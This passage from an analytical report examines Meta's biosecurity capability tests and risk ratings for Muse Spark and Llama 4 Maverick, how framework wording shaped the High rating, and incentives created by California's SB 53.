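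By that standard, Meta's bottleneck tests rightly focus on the steps that would otherwise stop an attacker, and models have not yet mastered the chemical and biological ones. But no other company has adopted the tests, outsiders cannot inspect them, and they score written answers instead of measuring how much a model improves a person's chances of success. They are better evidence than another set of knowledge questions, but they can't yet show how much the overall risk has changed.

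Anterola and colleagues point out that California's Senate Bill 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for missing an industry-wide standard. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, and Meta's softer actions at High and Critical may have that effect whether or not Meta intended it.

### What does the High rating reveal about 2025?

Meta released Llama 4 without publishing a rating, but later rated Muse Spark High. The difference could be due to a stronger model, new tests or new wording.

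Muse Spark is a stronger model than Maverick. Meta ran both on the same tests, and Muse Spark scored nearly twice as high in virology. On the three design tasks where Maverick scored zero, Muse Spark scored 4, 37 and 60. Changes to the framework could not have produced these differences. Meta had rebuilt its methods and data over the preceding nine months, and Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that it could now match Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing power.

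The contribution of the new tests is harder to judge because Meta based its decision largely on the bottleneck tasks but has published no results on them that can be attributed to Maverick. Models B and C failed every chemical task they were scored on, so a capable open-weight model can do very badly. Maverick might have done just as badly, or it might have passed enough of the biological and operational tasks to cause concern.

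The best clue about the wording comes from Model A, which anyone can download. It did about as well as Muse Spark on the bottleneck tests, passing two fewer chemical tasks, one more biological task and the same number of operational ones. Under the 2025 framework, Meta justified releasing the Code World Model by comparing it with models already available. The same argument could have supported a Moderate rating for Muse Spark, especially because that framework allowed comparison with closed models and GPT-5.4 scored 49.5% in virology.

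This time, Meta wrote that it focused most on Muse Spark's "absolute performance", moving away from comparison with other models. That change may have decided the High rating, because under the 2025 text Meta's staff could have defended either rating with the same scores. A stronger model was probably necessary too, since a weak one would have failed the tests under any wording.

The rating suggests that the 2026 rules would have required much more work before Llama 4's release, but it does not show that Meta should have rated the model High. Maverick scored at or above expert level, which was high enough to warrant further tests, and Meta would have had to train the model further in biology before publishing the weights. Meta could still run the bottleneck tests on Maverick and publish the overall scores without revealing dangerous details.

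Model A is a more immediate problem. If Muse Spark's answers were good enough to justify a High rating before safeguards, Model A's were too, and no company controls how people use Model A.
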